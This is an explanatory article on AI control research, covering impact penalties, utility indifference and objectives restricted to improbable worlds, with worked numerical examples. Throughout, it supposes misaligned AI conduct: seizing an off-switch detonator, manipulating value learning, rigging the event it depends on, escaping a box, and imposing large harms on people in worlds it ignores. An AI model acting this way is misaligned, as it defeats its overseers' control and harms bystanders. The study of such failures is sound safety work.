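# Impact regularisation and restricting an agent's objective to a subset of possible worlds

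## What does it mean to restrict an objective to some possible worlds?

Impact regularisation and objective restriction are two proposals for making a powerful artificial agent safe when its designers cannot write down everything they value. In impact regularisation, the designers subtract from the agent's score a penalty that grows with the agent's effect on the world. In objective restriction, they give the agent a goal that counts only if some chosen event occurs, often a very unlikely one, and ensure that the agent has nothing to gain or lose otherwise. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, did much of the early work on both. Both use a few ideas from decision theory, which a small example can introduce.

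### Four worlds and a coin

A possible world is one complete way things could turn out, from beginning to end. Suppose Ruth and Sam are about to toss a fair coin for a garden plot. Ruth, who wants potatoes, gets the plot if the coin lands heads, and Sam, who wants a lawn, gets it if the coin lands tails. The evening before the toss, a gardening machine can either plant potatoes or leave the ground bare. If every other detail stays fixed, there are four possible worlds. An event is a set of possible worlds, so the event "heads" is the pair of worlds in which the coin lands heads. Its probability is one half whatever the machine does.

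A utility function gives each possible world a number, with higher numbers for worlds the agent prefers. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), a short technical report that began this line of work, likewise starts with the set of all possible worlds and a function from that set to the real numbers. Here are two utility functions for the machine, with invented figures.

| Possible world | Original utility | Restricted utility |
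|---|---|---|
| Planted, heads | 10 | 10 |
| Bare, heads | 4 | 4 |
| Planted, tails | 0 | 3 |
| Bare, tails | 8 | 3 |

The expected utility of an action is the average utility of the worlds it might lead to, weighted by how probable each one is given the action:

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) · u(w), summed over all possible worlds w.

With the original numbers, planting has an expected utility of 5 (half of 10 plus half of 0) and leaving the ground bare has 6. A machine that maximises expected utility leaves the ground bare.

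In the right-hand column, the designers keep the numbers for heads and assign 3 to both tails worlds. The heads worlds are the included worlds, meaning that the machine's utility varies across them. The tails worlds are the excluded worlds. A utility function that is constant across all the excluded worlds is called a restricted utility function. Planting now has an expected utility of 6.5 and leaving the ground bare has 3.5, so the machine plants.

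An agent can often observe something before it acts. It then needs a policy, which is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. If the machine sees the coin before it digs, its best policy under the original utilities is to plant after heads and leave the ground bare after tails, for an expected utility of 9. Under the restricted utilities, it still plants after heads, but after tails planting and not planting both score 3, so it has no reason to prefer either.

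The number 3 is arbitrary only as long as the machine cannot tamper with the coin. A machine that could load the coin would load it towards heads, because a planted heads world scores 10 and any tails world scores 3. If the designers had written 100 in the tails rows, the machine would load it towards tails. Armstrong makes the general point in *Utility vs Probability* (2015). Designers can deal with the problem by choosing an event outside the agent's control. In his 2010 report, Armstrong prefers a quantum measurement to a coin toss partly because its probability stays fixed. Designers can also apply utility indifference, a correction that makes the agent expect equal utility whatever the event's outcome.

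Restricting the machine's objective does not change its beliefs. The machine still thinks tails has a probability of one half, and it may know what potatoes would do to Sam's lawn. In the comments on *Utility vs Probability*, Armstrong said that an agent that concludes "I am in an impossible world" seemed to him more dangerous than one that concludes it is in "a world I cannot improve or worsen". When another commenter asked for a case in which the two agents would act differently, Armstrong did not have one. He admitted that his real reason was that every proposal he had heard for giving an AI false beliefs seemed to fail. He then added the better argument that anyone who alters one probability has to alter many related ones to match, whereas a change of utility is consistent from the start.

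### Why take away an agent's stake in the world?

Weak systems mostly pursue simple goals in the ways people intend. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider what happens when a very powerful AI has the same goals. It could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or get rid of a patient's cancer by killing her. A naive goal of making paperclips would require it to take over the Earth's resources, since that yields the most paperclips. The usual repair is to add safety clauses, beginning with "don't kill anyone". As the AI grows more powerful, it has more ways to do damage, so the clauses must also cover imprisonment, loss of happiness, and loss of liberty or free will, and it is hard to see where the list would stop.

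Designers might let the agent learn human values instead of coding them, but this can give it a motive to manipulate the learning process. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) attributes that motive to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones. Physical safeguards have a similar weakness. *New(ish) AI control ideas* (Armstrong, 2015) lists stock objections to safety proposals, including that adding restrictions encourages an AI to hack them.

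The 2010 report opens with an example of this. Someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI can respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which adds only slight difficulty for a superlatively intelligent system. Now suppose the AI is indifferent to whether the explosives go off, but is otherwise unchanged. A plan to defect that includes seizing the detonator has more steps, and more ways to fail, than one that ignores it. So the AI most likely ignores it, and the person can still set off the explosives. This approach appeals to Armstrong because the designers don't need to understand the AI's goals, which he assumes are too complicated for them to follow. They only need to be able to modify its utility function.

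A restricted objective applies the same idea to a whole world instead of one detonator. The designers choose an event so improbable that it almost certainly won't occur in the actual world, and the agent's objective counts only the worlds in which it does. The agent then plans for those rare worlds and gains nothing in the actual world by deceiving its designers or seizing their resources. The designers hope that it will therefore leave their world alone, without their having to list the harms it should avoid.

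Caring only about some possible worlds is different from caring only about a small region of the actual one. An agent that cares only about a single room may still want the power station down the road, because electricity is useful in the room. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the task as making an AI that cares about a small part of the world and also does "not want to interfere with the larger world to optimize that smaller part". Possible worlds are alternatives to one another, so if the coin lands tails, no potato from Sam's plot will feed Ruth in a world where it landed heads. The agent doesn't value what happens in an excluded world after the coin has landed and, at least through ordinary causes, can't use it to get what it does value. This is an advantage over restricting the agent's concern to a single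 room, but it doesn't apply to actions the agent takes before the coin lands.

### Charging the agent for its impact

With an impact penalty, the agent's objective still covers every possible world. Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI an ordinary goal and subtract a penalty that grows with its impact, meaning how much its behaviour changes the world. They measure the change against a baseline, which is how the world would probably have gone if the AI had never been turned on. They hope the AI would make a few more paperclips or kill a few cancer cells and otherwise do nothing disruptive. Side effects are effects that the objective does not include, and the penalty should keep them small without anyone having to name them in advance.

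Impact in this sense has to distinguish important changes from mere physical differences, because everything an agent does or fails to do rearranges particles, and the rearrangements compound over time. Armstrong and Levinstein remark that it matters little whether the atoms of the US president sit slightly to the left of where they would have been, but a great deal whether the AI escapes and kills everyone. Their harder case is an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for the candidate who then wins. Although the consequence is large, they would still count the AI's impact as low, because any number of trifles could have swung so close an election. They look for changes that someone could have predicted beforehand.

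The two approaches lead to different actions in the garden example. Suppose the machine keeps its original utilities but loses 7 points for digging up the plot, with the bare plot as the baseline. Even if it knew that the coin would land heads, planting would score 3 and leaving the ground alone would score 4, so it would leave the ground alone, whereas the restricted machine digs. The penalty gave the machine a preference for changing little in both Ruth's worlds and Sam's, while restriction removed its preferences about Sam's worlds.

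An agent can act on an added preference, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this was dangerous. Commenting on Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), he argued that an AI with a huge penalty to minimise over the whole world is likely to exert a great deal of power. In his example, an AI answers "yes" to a question, the sight of the answer makes the reader sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, breaks out and destroys Florida itself, imitating a hurricane as closely as it can, to undo the effect of its answer. A commenter disagreed, replying that the penalty depends on what the AI believes when it acts, and that moving a few electrons barely changes the probability it gives to any particular later event. That seems right for effects too complex to foresee,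 but Yudkowsky's AI has traced the hurricane's absence to the sneeze, so a designer would still have to decide how the penalty should treat effects that the agent can trace. A restricted agent in an excluded world would have no reason either to destroy Florida or to spare it.

### Where the two ideas came from

Armstrong's 2010 report introduced indifference to a chosen event. The 2012 post added the penalty and asked readers for mathematical tools. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013) applied the penalty to a deliberately unrealistic case, in which an AI builds a paperclip inside a box shortly before a bomb destroys the contents. That post equates reduced impact with what Bostrom calls "domesticity". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes limits on what an AI can do from choices about what it wants, as John Danaher explains in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014). Domesticity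 is a choice about what the AI wants, because its goals limit the range of things it wants to interfere with. Armstrong also worked on how to get useful work from such an AI, and *Reduced impact AI* (2013) uses the example of a comet heading for Earth and a giant laser on the moon. In early 2015 he came up with sixteen ideas on a solitary retreat, which MIRI sponsored, according to its post *Recent AI control brainstorming by Stuart Armstrong* (2015). *Utility vs Probability* followed in March. It treats utility indifference as a special case of multiplying an agent's utilities by one factor in some worlds and another factor elsewhere. Where the factor is zero, the utilities become constant. Armstrong's paper with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein appeared later that year and combines restriction with the penalty.

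### Wanting, having and harming

The restricted machine will never give up anything to change what happens in Sam's worlds, so in that sense it has no incentive to affect them. But it digs before the toss, and the digging has consequences whichever way the coin lands. If it lands tails, Sam finds potatoes where he meant to have a lawn. The restriction caused this harm, because the machine's original utilities counted outcomes on tails and would have led it to leave the ground bare. If Sam had liked potatoes, the effect would have been just as large, but he would have been pleased.

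Armstrong and Levinstein describe a case in which an otherwise unwanted effect is welcome. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, must aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, each supplying one coordinate. Alice cares only about worlds in which Bob is off, and she must keep her impact low in those worlds. If Bob is off, the laser will miss because it lacks his coordinate, so Alice can supply her correct coordinate and change almost nothing. Bob likewise cares only about worlds in which Alice is off, so he can supply his. In fact both are on, so the laser hits and the Earth survives, which is an enormous effect on a world that neither AI had any preference about.

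The same indifference could have much worse results. In *High impact from low impact* (2015), Armstrong concedes that an agent in Alice's position could build a second agent that behaves nicely as long as the other AI is off and "completely crazily" when it is on. This could happen even if Alice doesn't want the second agent to behave crazily, because her utilities give her no reason to prevent it.

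An agent that wants to change little can still change a lot if people notice it. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that reports and discussion of the mere fact that an AI did something could alter economic policy or the later development of AI. They therefore propose keeping the AI in a sealed box, so that people outside cannot tell whether it is running. The box is not meant to contain the AI, since *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* assumes that the AI could easily escape and spread across the universe. The paper counts the design a success only if the AI does not want to do so.

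Showing that an agent does not want to affect our world does not show that it won't, or that any effect would be harmless. In *New(ish) AI control ideas*, Armstrong's rule is that nobody should expect a system to behave nicely by default, and that whoever wants nice behaviour has to define it and put it in by hand. A restricted utility function does not define nice behaviour towards the excluded worlds, so how the agent treats them depends on what its plans for the included worlds happen to involve.

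## How does the restriction change what the agent chooses?

A restricted utility function does not change the agent's beliefs, but the agent chooses as if it were certain of being in one of the included worlds. This is because expected utility is a sum of terms, each a probability times a utility, so multiplying the utility by some factor has the same effect as multiplying the probability by that factor.

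### Trading utility for odds

Let X be an event that the agent cannot affect, and let ¬X mean that X does not happen. In *Utility vs Probability*, Armstrong splits the expected utility of an action a into two parts:

EU(a) = P(X) · u(a | X) + P(¬X) · u(a | ¬X).

Here u(a | X) is the average utility of the worlds that a might lead to if X happens. To compare a with another action b, subtract one expected utility from the other. Write D(X) for the advantage of a over b if X happens and D(¬X) for its advantage if X doesn't:

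EU(a) − EU(b) = P(X) · D(X) + P(¬X) · D(¬X).

Suppose the designers want the agent to act as if the odds on X, meaning the ratio of P(X) to P(¬X), were k times higher. They could change its beliefs. The new probabilities would be k · P(X) / N and P(¬X) / N, where N = k · P(X) + P(¬X) makes them add up to one. The advantage of a over b becomes

[k · P(X) · D(X) + P(¬X) · D(¬X)] / N.

Or they could leave the beliefs alone and multiply every utility in the X worlds by k. Then D(X) becomes k · D(X), and the advantage of a over b is

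k · P(X) · D(X) + P(¬X) · D(¬X).

The two results differ only by the positive number N, which is the same for every pair of actions. If a beats b on one calculation, it beats b on the other, so both agents rank all their actions in the same order. Armstrong works through the case k = 2, but the steps don't depend on that value.

The gardening machine that must act before the coin toss can serve as a check. With its original utilities, planting is 6 better than leaving the ground bare if the coin lands heads and 8 worse if it lands tails. With a fair coin, planting has an expected utility 1 lower, so the machine leaves the ground bare. If the designers double the odds on heads, the probability of heads becomes 2/3, and planting has an expected utility 4/3 higher. If they double the heads utilities instead, planting has an expected utility of 10 and leaving the ground bare has 8. This difference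 of 2 is 4/3 times N, where N is 1.5. The machine plants under either change.

Armstrong argues that utilities can be multiplied even though a utility scale has no natural zero, because only the differences between options matter. Adding 100 to every utility changes none of the agent's preferences, yet doubling 110 adds far more than doubling 10. But if the agent can't alter the chance of heads, an extra 100 in every heads world raises the expected utility of planting and of not planting by the same amount.

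### Counting the other worlds for nothing

The odds on X grow without limit as k rises. The designers can get the same effect by shrinking the utilities in the ¬X worlds towards zero. Once they reach zero, no ¬X world is better than any other, and the designers can replace the zero with any constant C. The X worlds are now the included worlds and the ¬X worlds are the excluded ones:

EU(a) = P(¬X) · C + P(X) · u(a | X).

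The first term is the same for every action, and so is the factor P(X) in the second. The agent therefore picks the action with the highest u(a | X), whether P(X) is one half or one in a billion billion, provided that it isn't zero. An ordinary agent gives little weight to a remote possibility because its actions also affect its utility in more likely ones, but a restricted agent's actions affect its utility only if X holds.

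Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, prove this for agents that observe and act over many steps. They call the effect "effective disbelief", because the agent acts as if it disbelieved in the excluded worlds. Their proof requires the event to be "unriggable". After any history of observations and actions, the probability of the event must be the same whatever policy the agent follows from then on. Let V(π, h) be the value of policy π after history h for the restricted agent, and let V*(π, h) be its value for an agent that has struck the ¬X worlds out of its beliefs. In the notation used here, they show that

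V(π, h) = P(¬X | h) · C + P(X | h) · V*(π, h).

The policy appears only in the last factor, so the same policy is best for both agents.

An agent that is convinced a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent that is unsure how the coin will land but whose reward is fixed at some constant if it lands heads, because losing the bet can't reduce a reward that is already fixed. By the same reasoning, an agent that cares only about a one-in-a-million event would stake everything it owns to win a penny if the event happens.

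Armstrong and O'Rourke also apply the method to a robot at a concert venue. The robot decides at the door who gets an "18 and over" wristband, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half the customers are old enough, and the robot's impression of their age is right two times in three. It gains a point for serving someone with a wristband, loses a point for serving someone without one, and loses a point whenever it asks for identification. A person checks one customer in a hundred at random, corrects any wrong wristband and deducts a point from the robot. The robot's best policy is to give everyone a wristband, because that sells more drinks. It can expect 0.99 points per customer this way, compared with about 0.50 if it relies on its impression of their age.

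Suppose the reward now counts only for the customers whom the person checks. Among them, giving a wristband to a teenager brings a penalty and no sale, because the person takes it away. The robot does best by judging customers by their appearance, and it does this with everyone, including the 99 in 100 whom nobody will check. It can't influence who gets checked, and it can never be sure that a customer has gone unchecked, because a correct wristband looks the same afterwards either way.

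### When the agent can influence the event

The constant C dropped out of the comparison only because every action left P(X) the same. If actions can change the probability, the formula becomes

EU(a) = C + P(X | a) · [u(a | X) − C].

The agent now multiplies the probability of the event by the amount it would gain over C if the event happened. As with the loaded coin, a low C gives it a reason to make the event more likely, and a C higher than anything it could achieve in the included worlds gives it a reason to prevent the event.

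Suppose the event has a probability of 0.01 unless the agent interferes. If the event happens, action a yields a utility of 10, b yields 11, and c yields 9. Action c also raises the event's probability to 0.02, and d makes the event impossible.

| Action | P(X) | Utility if X happens | EU with C = 0 | EU with C = 11 | EU with C = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01 | 10 | 0.10 | 10.99 | 19.90 |
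| b | 0.01 | 11 | 0.11 | 11.00 | 19.91 |
| c | 0.02 | 9 | 0.18 | 10.96 | 19.78 |
| d | 0 | none | 0 | 11.00 | 20.00 |

The designers want b, which is the best action if X happens. With C = 0, the agent picks c, which gives a worse result than b in the included worlds but makes those worlds more likely. With C = 20, it picks d, which prevents X, the event the design depends on.

Some values of C do work. The agent strictly prefers b when C is between 7 and 11, and at 11 it is indifferent between b and d. But the designers can find that range only if they know what each action achieves, and a new option can narrow it. If a fifth action yielded 10 and made the event certain, C would have to be at least 9.99. Designers who chose this method because they couldn't understand the agent's goals are unlikely to know enough to set C correctly.

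If designers can't find an event outside the agent's control, they may be able to construct one. When the agent can rig an event, Armstrong and O'Rourke instead use whether that event would have happened if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. For the concert robot, this means using whether a customer would have a wristband if the robot always asked for identification. That depends on the customer's age, which the robot can't change, so the robot serves only people it believes to be adults. The drawback is that actual wristbands no longer determine the reward, so a manager can't directly control what the robot does by handing one out.

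### Making both outcomes worth the same

Another repair is to choose the constant so that the agent expects equal utility whether the event happens or not. *Utility vs Probability* points out two difficulties. The expected utilities depend on the agent's probability estimates, so the designers can't set the constant without access to those estimates. The expected utilities may also become unequal again when the agent learns something new. Armstrong's example is a coin flip on which someone the AI dislikes has placed a bet.

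Suppose that person is a rival gardener who is equally likely to bet on heads or tails. The machine loses 8 points if the rival wins and gains 4 if it rains later in the day. Rain has a 50% chance and doesn't depend on the coin. Averaged over both possible bets, heads and tails each have a utility of 6, so the machine has no preference between them. Once it sees the rival bet on heads, the average utility is 2 for heads and 10 for tails, so the machine would load the coin toward tails if it could.

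The construction in Armstrong's 2010 report deals with this by balancing each possible history separately. Say that the event has two outcomes, X = 1 with probability p and X = 0 with probability 1 − p. Armstrong groups together all the worlds that have the same history up to the moment of the event. Each group E then divides into E₁, the worlds where X = 1, and E₀, the worlds where X = 0. Let U(S) be the probability-weighted average utility of a set of worlds S. The corrected utility function v is

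- v(w) = u(w) for worlds in E₀, and for worlds in which the event never comes up;
- v(w) = u(w) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) for worlds in E₁.

For the coin, X = 1 means tails and X = 0 means heads. Each cell below gives the utility without rain, then with rain.

| History before the toss | Heads, original | Tails, original | Shift to tails | Tails, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival bets on heads | 0 or 4 (average 2) | 8 or 12 (average 10) | −8 | 0 or 4 (average 2) |
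| Rival bets on tails | 8 or 12 (average 10) | 0 or 4 (average 2) | +8 | 8 or 12 (average 10) |

Heads and tails now have the same average score in each row, so seeing the bet gives the machine no motive to tamper with the coin. The correction changes the score of every tails world in a row by the same amount, so rain is still worth 4 points after tails, and the machine keeps its preferences about events after the toss.

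Armstrong's theorem is that an agent maximising v is indifferent to the value of p until the event takes place, so its earlier decisions are the same for every p. The proof is short. The average of v over E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀), which is U(E₀), and v leaves the E₀ worlds as they were. Before the event, the agent cannot tell the worlds in a group apart, so new evidence either rules out the whole group or leaves all of it standing. In any group that remains, the expected utility is

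p · U(E₀) + (1 − p) · U(E₀) = U(E₀),

and p has dropped out. The printed proof gives the probability of X = 0 as p − 1, which can't be right because it is never positive. It should be 1 − p. The same slip occurs in the lemma that follows, where the correct relation is P(S₀) = P(S₁) · (1 − p) / p. Neither slip affects the result.

The remaining term, U(E₀), is what the agent would expect if X = 0 were certain. So before the toss, the corrected machine plans as if the coin will land heads. It won't touch the coin, but it will try to persuade its rival to bet on tails, because a world with that bet is worth 10 to it, compared with 2 for the other bet. An agent can therefore be indifferent to how an event turns out and still care about other things connected with the event.

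The same idea fixes the example with four actions. Instead of giving every excluded world the same utility C, the designers give the excluded worlds that follow each action the average utility of the included worlds that follow it. Action a is then worth 10, b is worth 11 and c is worth 9, whatever the probability of the event, so the agent prefers b to a and c. Excluded worlds can now differ in utility, but those with the same history up to the event still have the same utility, so the agent is still indifferent between its options once the event has failed to happen. Action d remains a problem because it leaves no included worlds to average, so the calculation divides zero by zero. Armstrong warned of this case in 2010, and it is another reason he chose a quantum measurement, since the agent can't discover beforehand that one outcome is impossible.

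The correction would be hard to apply to a real system because people are unlikely to be able to sort every possible world by its history. An AI would be better at the sorting, but Armstrong thinks it could be dangerous to leave the job to a system that is rewriting both itself and its model of the world. His lemma helps a little because the two averages also agree for any collection of groups, so an AI can start with coarse groups and divide them later without invalidating its earlier calculations. Designers who have only a crude version of the utility function can use the same fact to check that the correction is still in place.

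An AI that changes its own goals might also drop the correction. Armstrong expects it to replace one corrected utility function with another corrected one unless it has an outside reason not to, such as another agent's vow to blow up any AI with a corrected utility function. He also notes that the AI might come to value defecting more in worlds where the event never comes up, which the correction doesn't affect.

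The event can also be a change in the agent's own goals. In his paper on motivated value selection, Armstrong imagines an agent that can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and thinks it equally likely that cakes or deaths are what is right. It can ask which, and it foresees that the answer will be cakes. If it asks, it will bake the cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the deaths and expect to score half of 3, or 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Giving it an extra 0.5 for asking would remove its motive to stay ignorant. Armstrong adapts his 2010 idea to design an agent that pursues one goal fully before a change and another fully afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change. Schemes for making an agent accept shutdown use the same technique.

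### False thermodynamic miracles

Armstrong looked to physics for events that are improbable enough and that the agent cannot influence. The random thermal motion of particles in a wire could, in principle, erase a message passing through and replace it with another, though nobody should expect to see this happen.

Suppose the designers send the message ON down a wire, and let X be the event that thermal motion overwrites the message with a random string. The AI's utility varies only across worlds in which X happens, so worlds where the message gets through untouched don't affect its choices, even though it assigns them nearly all the probability. Random overwriting nearly always produces gibberish, so the AI acts as if gibberish will arrive instead of ON.

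When ON arrives, the most likely explanation is that the message was never overwritten. Worlds where that is true are excluded, meaning that the AI's actions in them make no difference to its utility. The AI therefore acts as if it is in the only kind of included world still possible, where thermal motion overwrote ON and by pure chance wrote ON again. For a message of 100 binary digits, the chance of this, given that overwriting took place, is one in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Such a miracle leaves no other trace, so the world from then on is the same as if the message had gone through normally, and the AI behaves like an ordinary AI that has received ON. The miracle is called "false" because the AI acts on it although it almost certainly never occurred.

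*JFK was not assassinated prior probability zero events* explains why Armstrong relies on noisy wires, quantum events and chaotic processes. He wants the agent to act as if a message won't be read, but otherwise to treat the present world as normal. For the supposed event X and any earlier fact B, P(B | X) should be close to P(B), while the probabilities of later facts may change by any amount. A random event works because knowing that it happened gives the agent almost no information about what came before. Armstrong says the process need not be truly random, as long as the agent can't work out its consequences. If the agent could predict a chaotic process better than its designers thought, supposing X would lead it to infer a different past, and it might act on that inference in ways they hadn't foreseen.

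### After the event has failed

The agent usually finds out eventually that the event hasn't happened. If it is certain of this, every policy has the value C, so the policies tie, as they did for the gardening machine after tails. What the agent does next then depends on how its designers programmed it to break ties.

A real agent would rarely be certain whether X had happened. Suppose X has a probability of 0.01, and the agent's sensor reports the wrong outcome once in a million readings. After the sensor reports that X has failed, the probability that X happened is about one in a hundred million. This probability scales all the differences between the agent's options equally, so their ranking stays the same, and the agent does whatever would be best if X had happened and the sensor were wrong.

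How strangely the agent would behave depends on the most likely way for the evidence to be mistaken. Armstrong's JFK post describes an agent that gives zero probability to President Kennedy having been assassinated. By the equivalence above, an agent that cares only about worlds without the assassination should behave in much the same way. If this agent had been in charge of security in Dallas, it would have sent the secret service home. Immediately after the shooting, it would believe in a vast conspiracy in which the films were fakes and the body was that of a twin or an actor.

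Armstrong argues that the agent's behaviour would become more normal with time. A conspiracy that has faked all the evidence so far will presumably continue, so the agent comes to expect new evidence to point to an assassination. After a thorough investigation, it may decide that a perfect conspiracy is less likely than a miracle, such as Lee Harvey Oswald missing and the president's head exploding at the same moment from unrelated natural causes. Its expectations about the future are then almost the same as anyone else's. Armstrong notes that this is a problem for anyone hoping to control an agent permanently by giving it one false belief.

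Armstrong calls the imagined miracle a "scrambling point", where two different pasts lead to the same future. The wire is an attempt to build one in advance, so that the agent has a harmless explanation and needn't look for conspirators. That explanation may be too improbable to work. Random overwriting would produce the 100-digit ON message by coincidence only once in 10³⁰ times, and the agent might see ON after an overwriting for other reasons. For example, someone might have restored the message from a copy or tampered with the agent's inputs. Even if the chance of tampering is only one in a billion, it far exceeds the chance of the coincidence, so the agent will act mainly on the assumption that tampering occurred. A shorter message would help, since a single binary digit survives random overwriting half the time. For a question-answering system, Armstrong's remedy is to reset it once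 someone has read its message, before it can act on what it has learned, but an agent that has to keep working can't be reset so easily.

### Is this just a false belief?

If a restricted agent bets, plans and investigates like an agent with a false belief, the two may not differ at all. One commenter on *Utility vs Probability* said that, in decision theory, probabilities and costs can be separated only arbitrarily, and cited a textbook by Bernardo and Smith. Armstrong also conceded to the commenter who wanted a case where the two agents would act differently that changing the agent's prior, meaning its probabilities before it sees any evidence, might be equivalent to changing its utilities. The commenter replied that the normal way to make X more likely is to raise the probability of every world in which X is true by the same factor, as if the agent had observed evidence for X. This keeps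 all the probabilities consistent and has the same effect as Armstrong's change to the utilities.

For events that the agent can't affect, the commenter seems to be right, and the proof by Armstrong and O'Rourke supports him. Changing the agent's beliefs can still differ from changing its utilities if designers alter a belief carelessly. Suppose they want a machine to treat heads as twice as likely as tails, and do it by making the machine believe that the coin is biased. The machine may study the coin, find that it is fair and go back to even odds. Studying the coin would not undo the change if designers had instead doubled the machine's utilities in the heads worlds, or doubled the probability of every heads world, so they should avoid changing one belief by itself.

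The methods also differ when the agent is certain that X has failed. The restricted agent's actions all tie, which is at least a well-defined result. An agent that had removed the ¬X worlds from its beliefs would have no worlds left, and calculating its expected utilities would require dividing by zero. Armstrong's worry about an agent that concludes it is in an impossible world therefore has some basis, but only for an agent that can be completely certain of what it has seen.

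The false belief and the restriction differ most clearly when the agent can influence the event, a case the commenter had set aside. In the example with four actions, an agent certain that X will happen sees no point in making X more likely and believes nothing could prevent it, so it picks b, as the designers wanted. The restricted agent knows the true probabilities and picks c or d unless the designers have chosen C well. The false belief would be safer here, and the restriction needs a correction to match it.

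Neither agent considers what its plan will do if X fails, so either kind of gardening machine would leave Sam with potatoes.

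## Can the agent still change the worlds it does not care about?

An agent with a restricted utility function can still change the excluded worlds, and in most designs it will. If it acts before it knows which kind of world it is in, it does the same thing in all of them, so the actions it chooses for the included worlds also affect the excluded ones. It is indifferent to the excluded worlds, so it has no reason to change them or to avoid changing them.

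### One policy for every world

The argument has four premises.

1. When the agent acts, its observations so far fit both included and excluded worlds.
2. A policy fixes what the agent does after each thing it might observe, so after the same observations the agent does the same thing in both kinds of world.
3. The agent follows the policy that gives it the most utility in the included worlds.
4. That policy contains an action that, in the excluded worlds, changes something people care about.

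The agent therefore changes something people care about in the excluded worlds, even though its utility there is the same whether or not it does.

The second premise is close to a definition. A policy may make some choices at random, but with the same probabilities in both kinds of world. The third premise holds for any event the agent can't influence.

The first premise is often part of the design. In his 2010 report, Armstrong relies on the agent being unable to tell worlds with the same history apart until the event, so it takes the same actions in all of them before then.

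Whether the fourth premise is true depends on what the agent can do. A program that can only print "yes" or "no" has fewer ways to do damage than a machine that can ruin a lawn with a spade.

A restricted agent does good in the excluded worlds only because it follows the same policy in all worlds. The concert robot, for instance, treated unchecked customers the same way as checked ones. This worked out well because the behaviour that scored best with checked customers was also what the designers wanted for unchecked ones, but the restriction does not guarantee such a match.

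### A tenth of a point against a thousand

Suppose the included event has a probability of 0.01 whatever the agent does, and the agent assigns a constant utility of 0 to every excluded world, where the event doesn't happen. Action a gives the agent a utility of 10 if the event happens and harms nobody if it doesn't. Action b gives the agent 10.1 if the event happens, but does people 1,000 units of harm in every excluded world.

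| Action | Agent's utility if the event happens | Cost to people if it doesn't | Agent's expected utility | Expected cost to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| b | 10.1 | 1,000 | 0.101 | 990 |

The agent picks b to gain 0.001 in expected utility, and the expected loss to people is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. The loss isn't its aim, and it would have picked b for the same reason if b had brought people a benefit of 1,000 instead.

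Choosing a rarer event makes things slightly worse. At a probability of one in a million, the agent still picks b, even though its expected gain falls to 0.0000001 and the expected loss to people rises to 999.999. The designers almost certainly live in the world where people suffer the loss from b.

An action might do people great harm without lowering the agent's score in the included worlds. One possible reason is that the agent's objective ignores the harm in every world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase on the way. According to the paper, an objective that covers one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects". In this case, better design for the included worlds would also help the excluded ones. If the robot loses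 points for a broken vase in the included worlds, and the same route breaks the vase in both kinds of world, it will take another route in both.

That repair fails when the harm occurs only if the event doesn't happen. Suppose that before the coin toss, the gardening machine hires a contractor who will help plant Ruth's potatoes if the coin lands heads and take Sam's tools as payment if it lands tails. Nobody loses tools in the heads worlds, so even an objective that strictly forbids theft there would allow the arrangement.

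Designers might give the agent a little concern for people in the excluded worlds. In the example, very little would do. If the agent counted the cost to people at a weight of ε, the advantage of b over a would be

0.01 × 0.1 − ε × 0.99 × 1,000 = 0.001 − 990ε,

which is negative once ε is more than about one millionth. But a weight that looks tiny may not be tiny in its effects, because the excluded worlds are so much more probable. If the event had a probability of one in 10³⁰, as a false thermodynamic miracle might, a weight of one millionth would make the agent care about 10²⁴ times more about the excluded worlds than about the included ones. It would be an ordinary agent with a stake in the actual world, and would have the motives for interfering that the restriction was meant to remove. The designers would also have to say what counts as a cost to people, which is the problem they were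 trying to avoid.

### Trading away the likely worlds

When Armstrong presented the idea of false thermodynamic miracles, one commenter objected that an AI with such a utility function would trade away anything in the worlds without the miracle to gain utility in the worlds with it. The commenter called creating a copy of such an AI "really, really dangerous" and expected the copy to try to escape if its designers kept it in a box.

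Betting odds show how extreme the trades could be. If an event has a probability of 0.01, someone who loses 1,000 when it fails to happen must gain 99,000 when it does to break even on average, since 0.99 × 1,000 = 0.01 × 99,000. If the losses and gains in the table were in the same units, action b would be a bet in which the agent risks 1,000 to gain 0.1. An ordinary agent would refuse this bet, but a restricted agent accepts it because the loss falls on others, in worlds that don't affect its utility.

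Another participant answered the objection by writing out the agent's expected utility and pointing out that maximising it is the same as maximising utility given that the miracle happens. The objector accepted the mathematics, but worried that an AI in an imperfect simulation might notice and try to get out. The reply was that the proposal wasn't a boxing scheme and that the original AI would pose the same risk of escape. That may be right about escape, since an AI with an ordinary goal may also want to leave its box. But it doesn't answer the complaint about trades, because under the formula the modified AI, unlike the original, wouldn't count what it lost in the likely worlds.

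In related discussions, Armstrong addresses a narrower worry. A commenter suggested that an AI acting as if noise had destroyed its message would also act on whatever it inferred from that. If people then seemed to know the message anyway, the AI might conclude that they had some unknown way of recovering it, and change its messages to influence them. Armstrong answered that before the AI sees evidence that someone has read the message, "it will behave the way we want", because recovery is so unlikely in the worlds it cares about that it wouldn't bother trying to influence readers. It might start once it saw such evidence, but by then the designers would have turned it off, or would have used its willingness to accept correction to change its goals.

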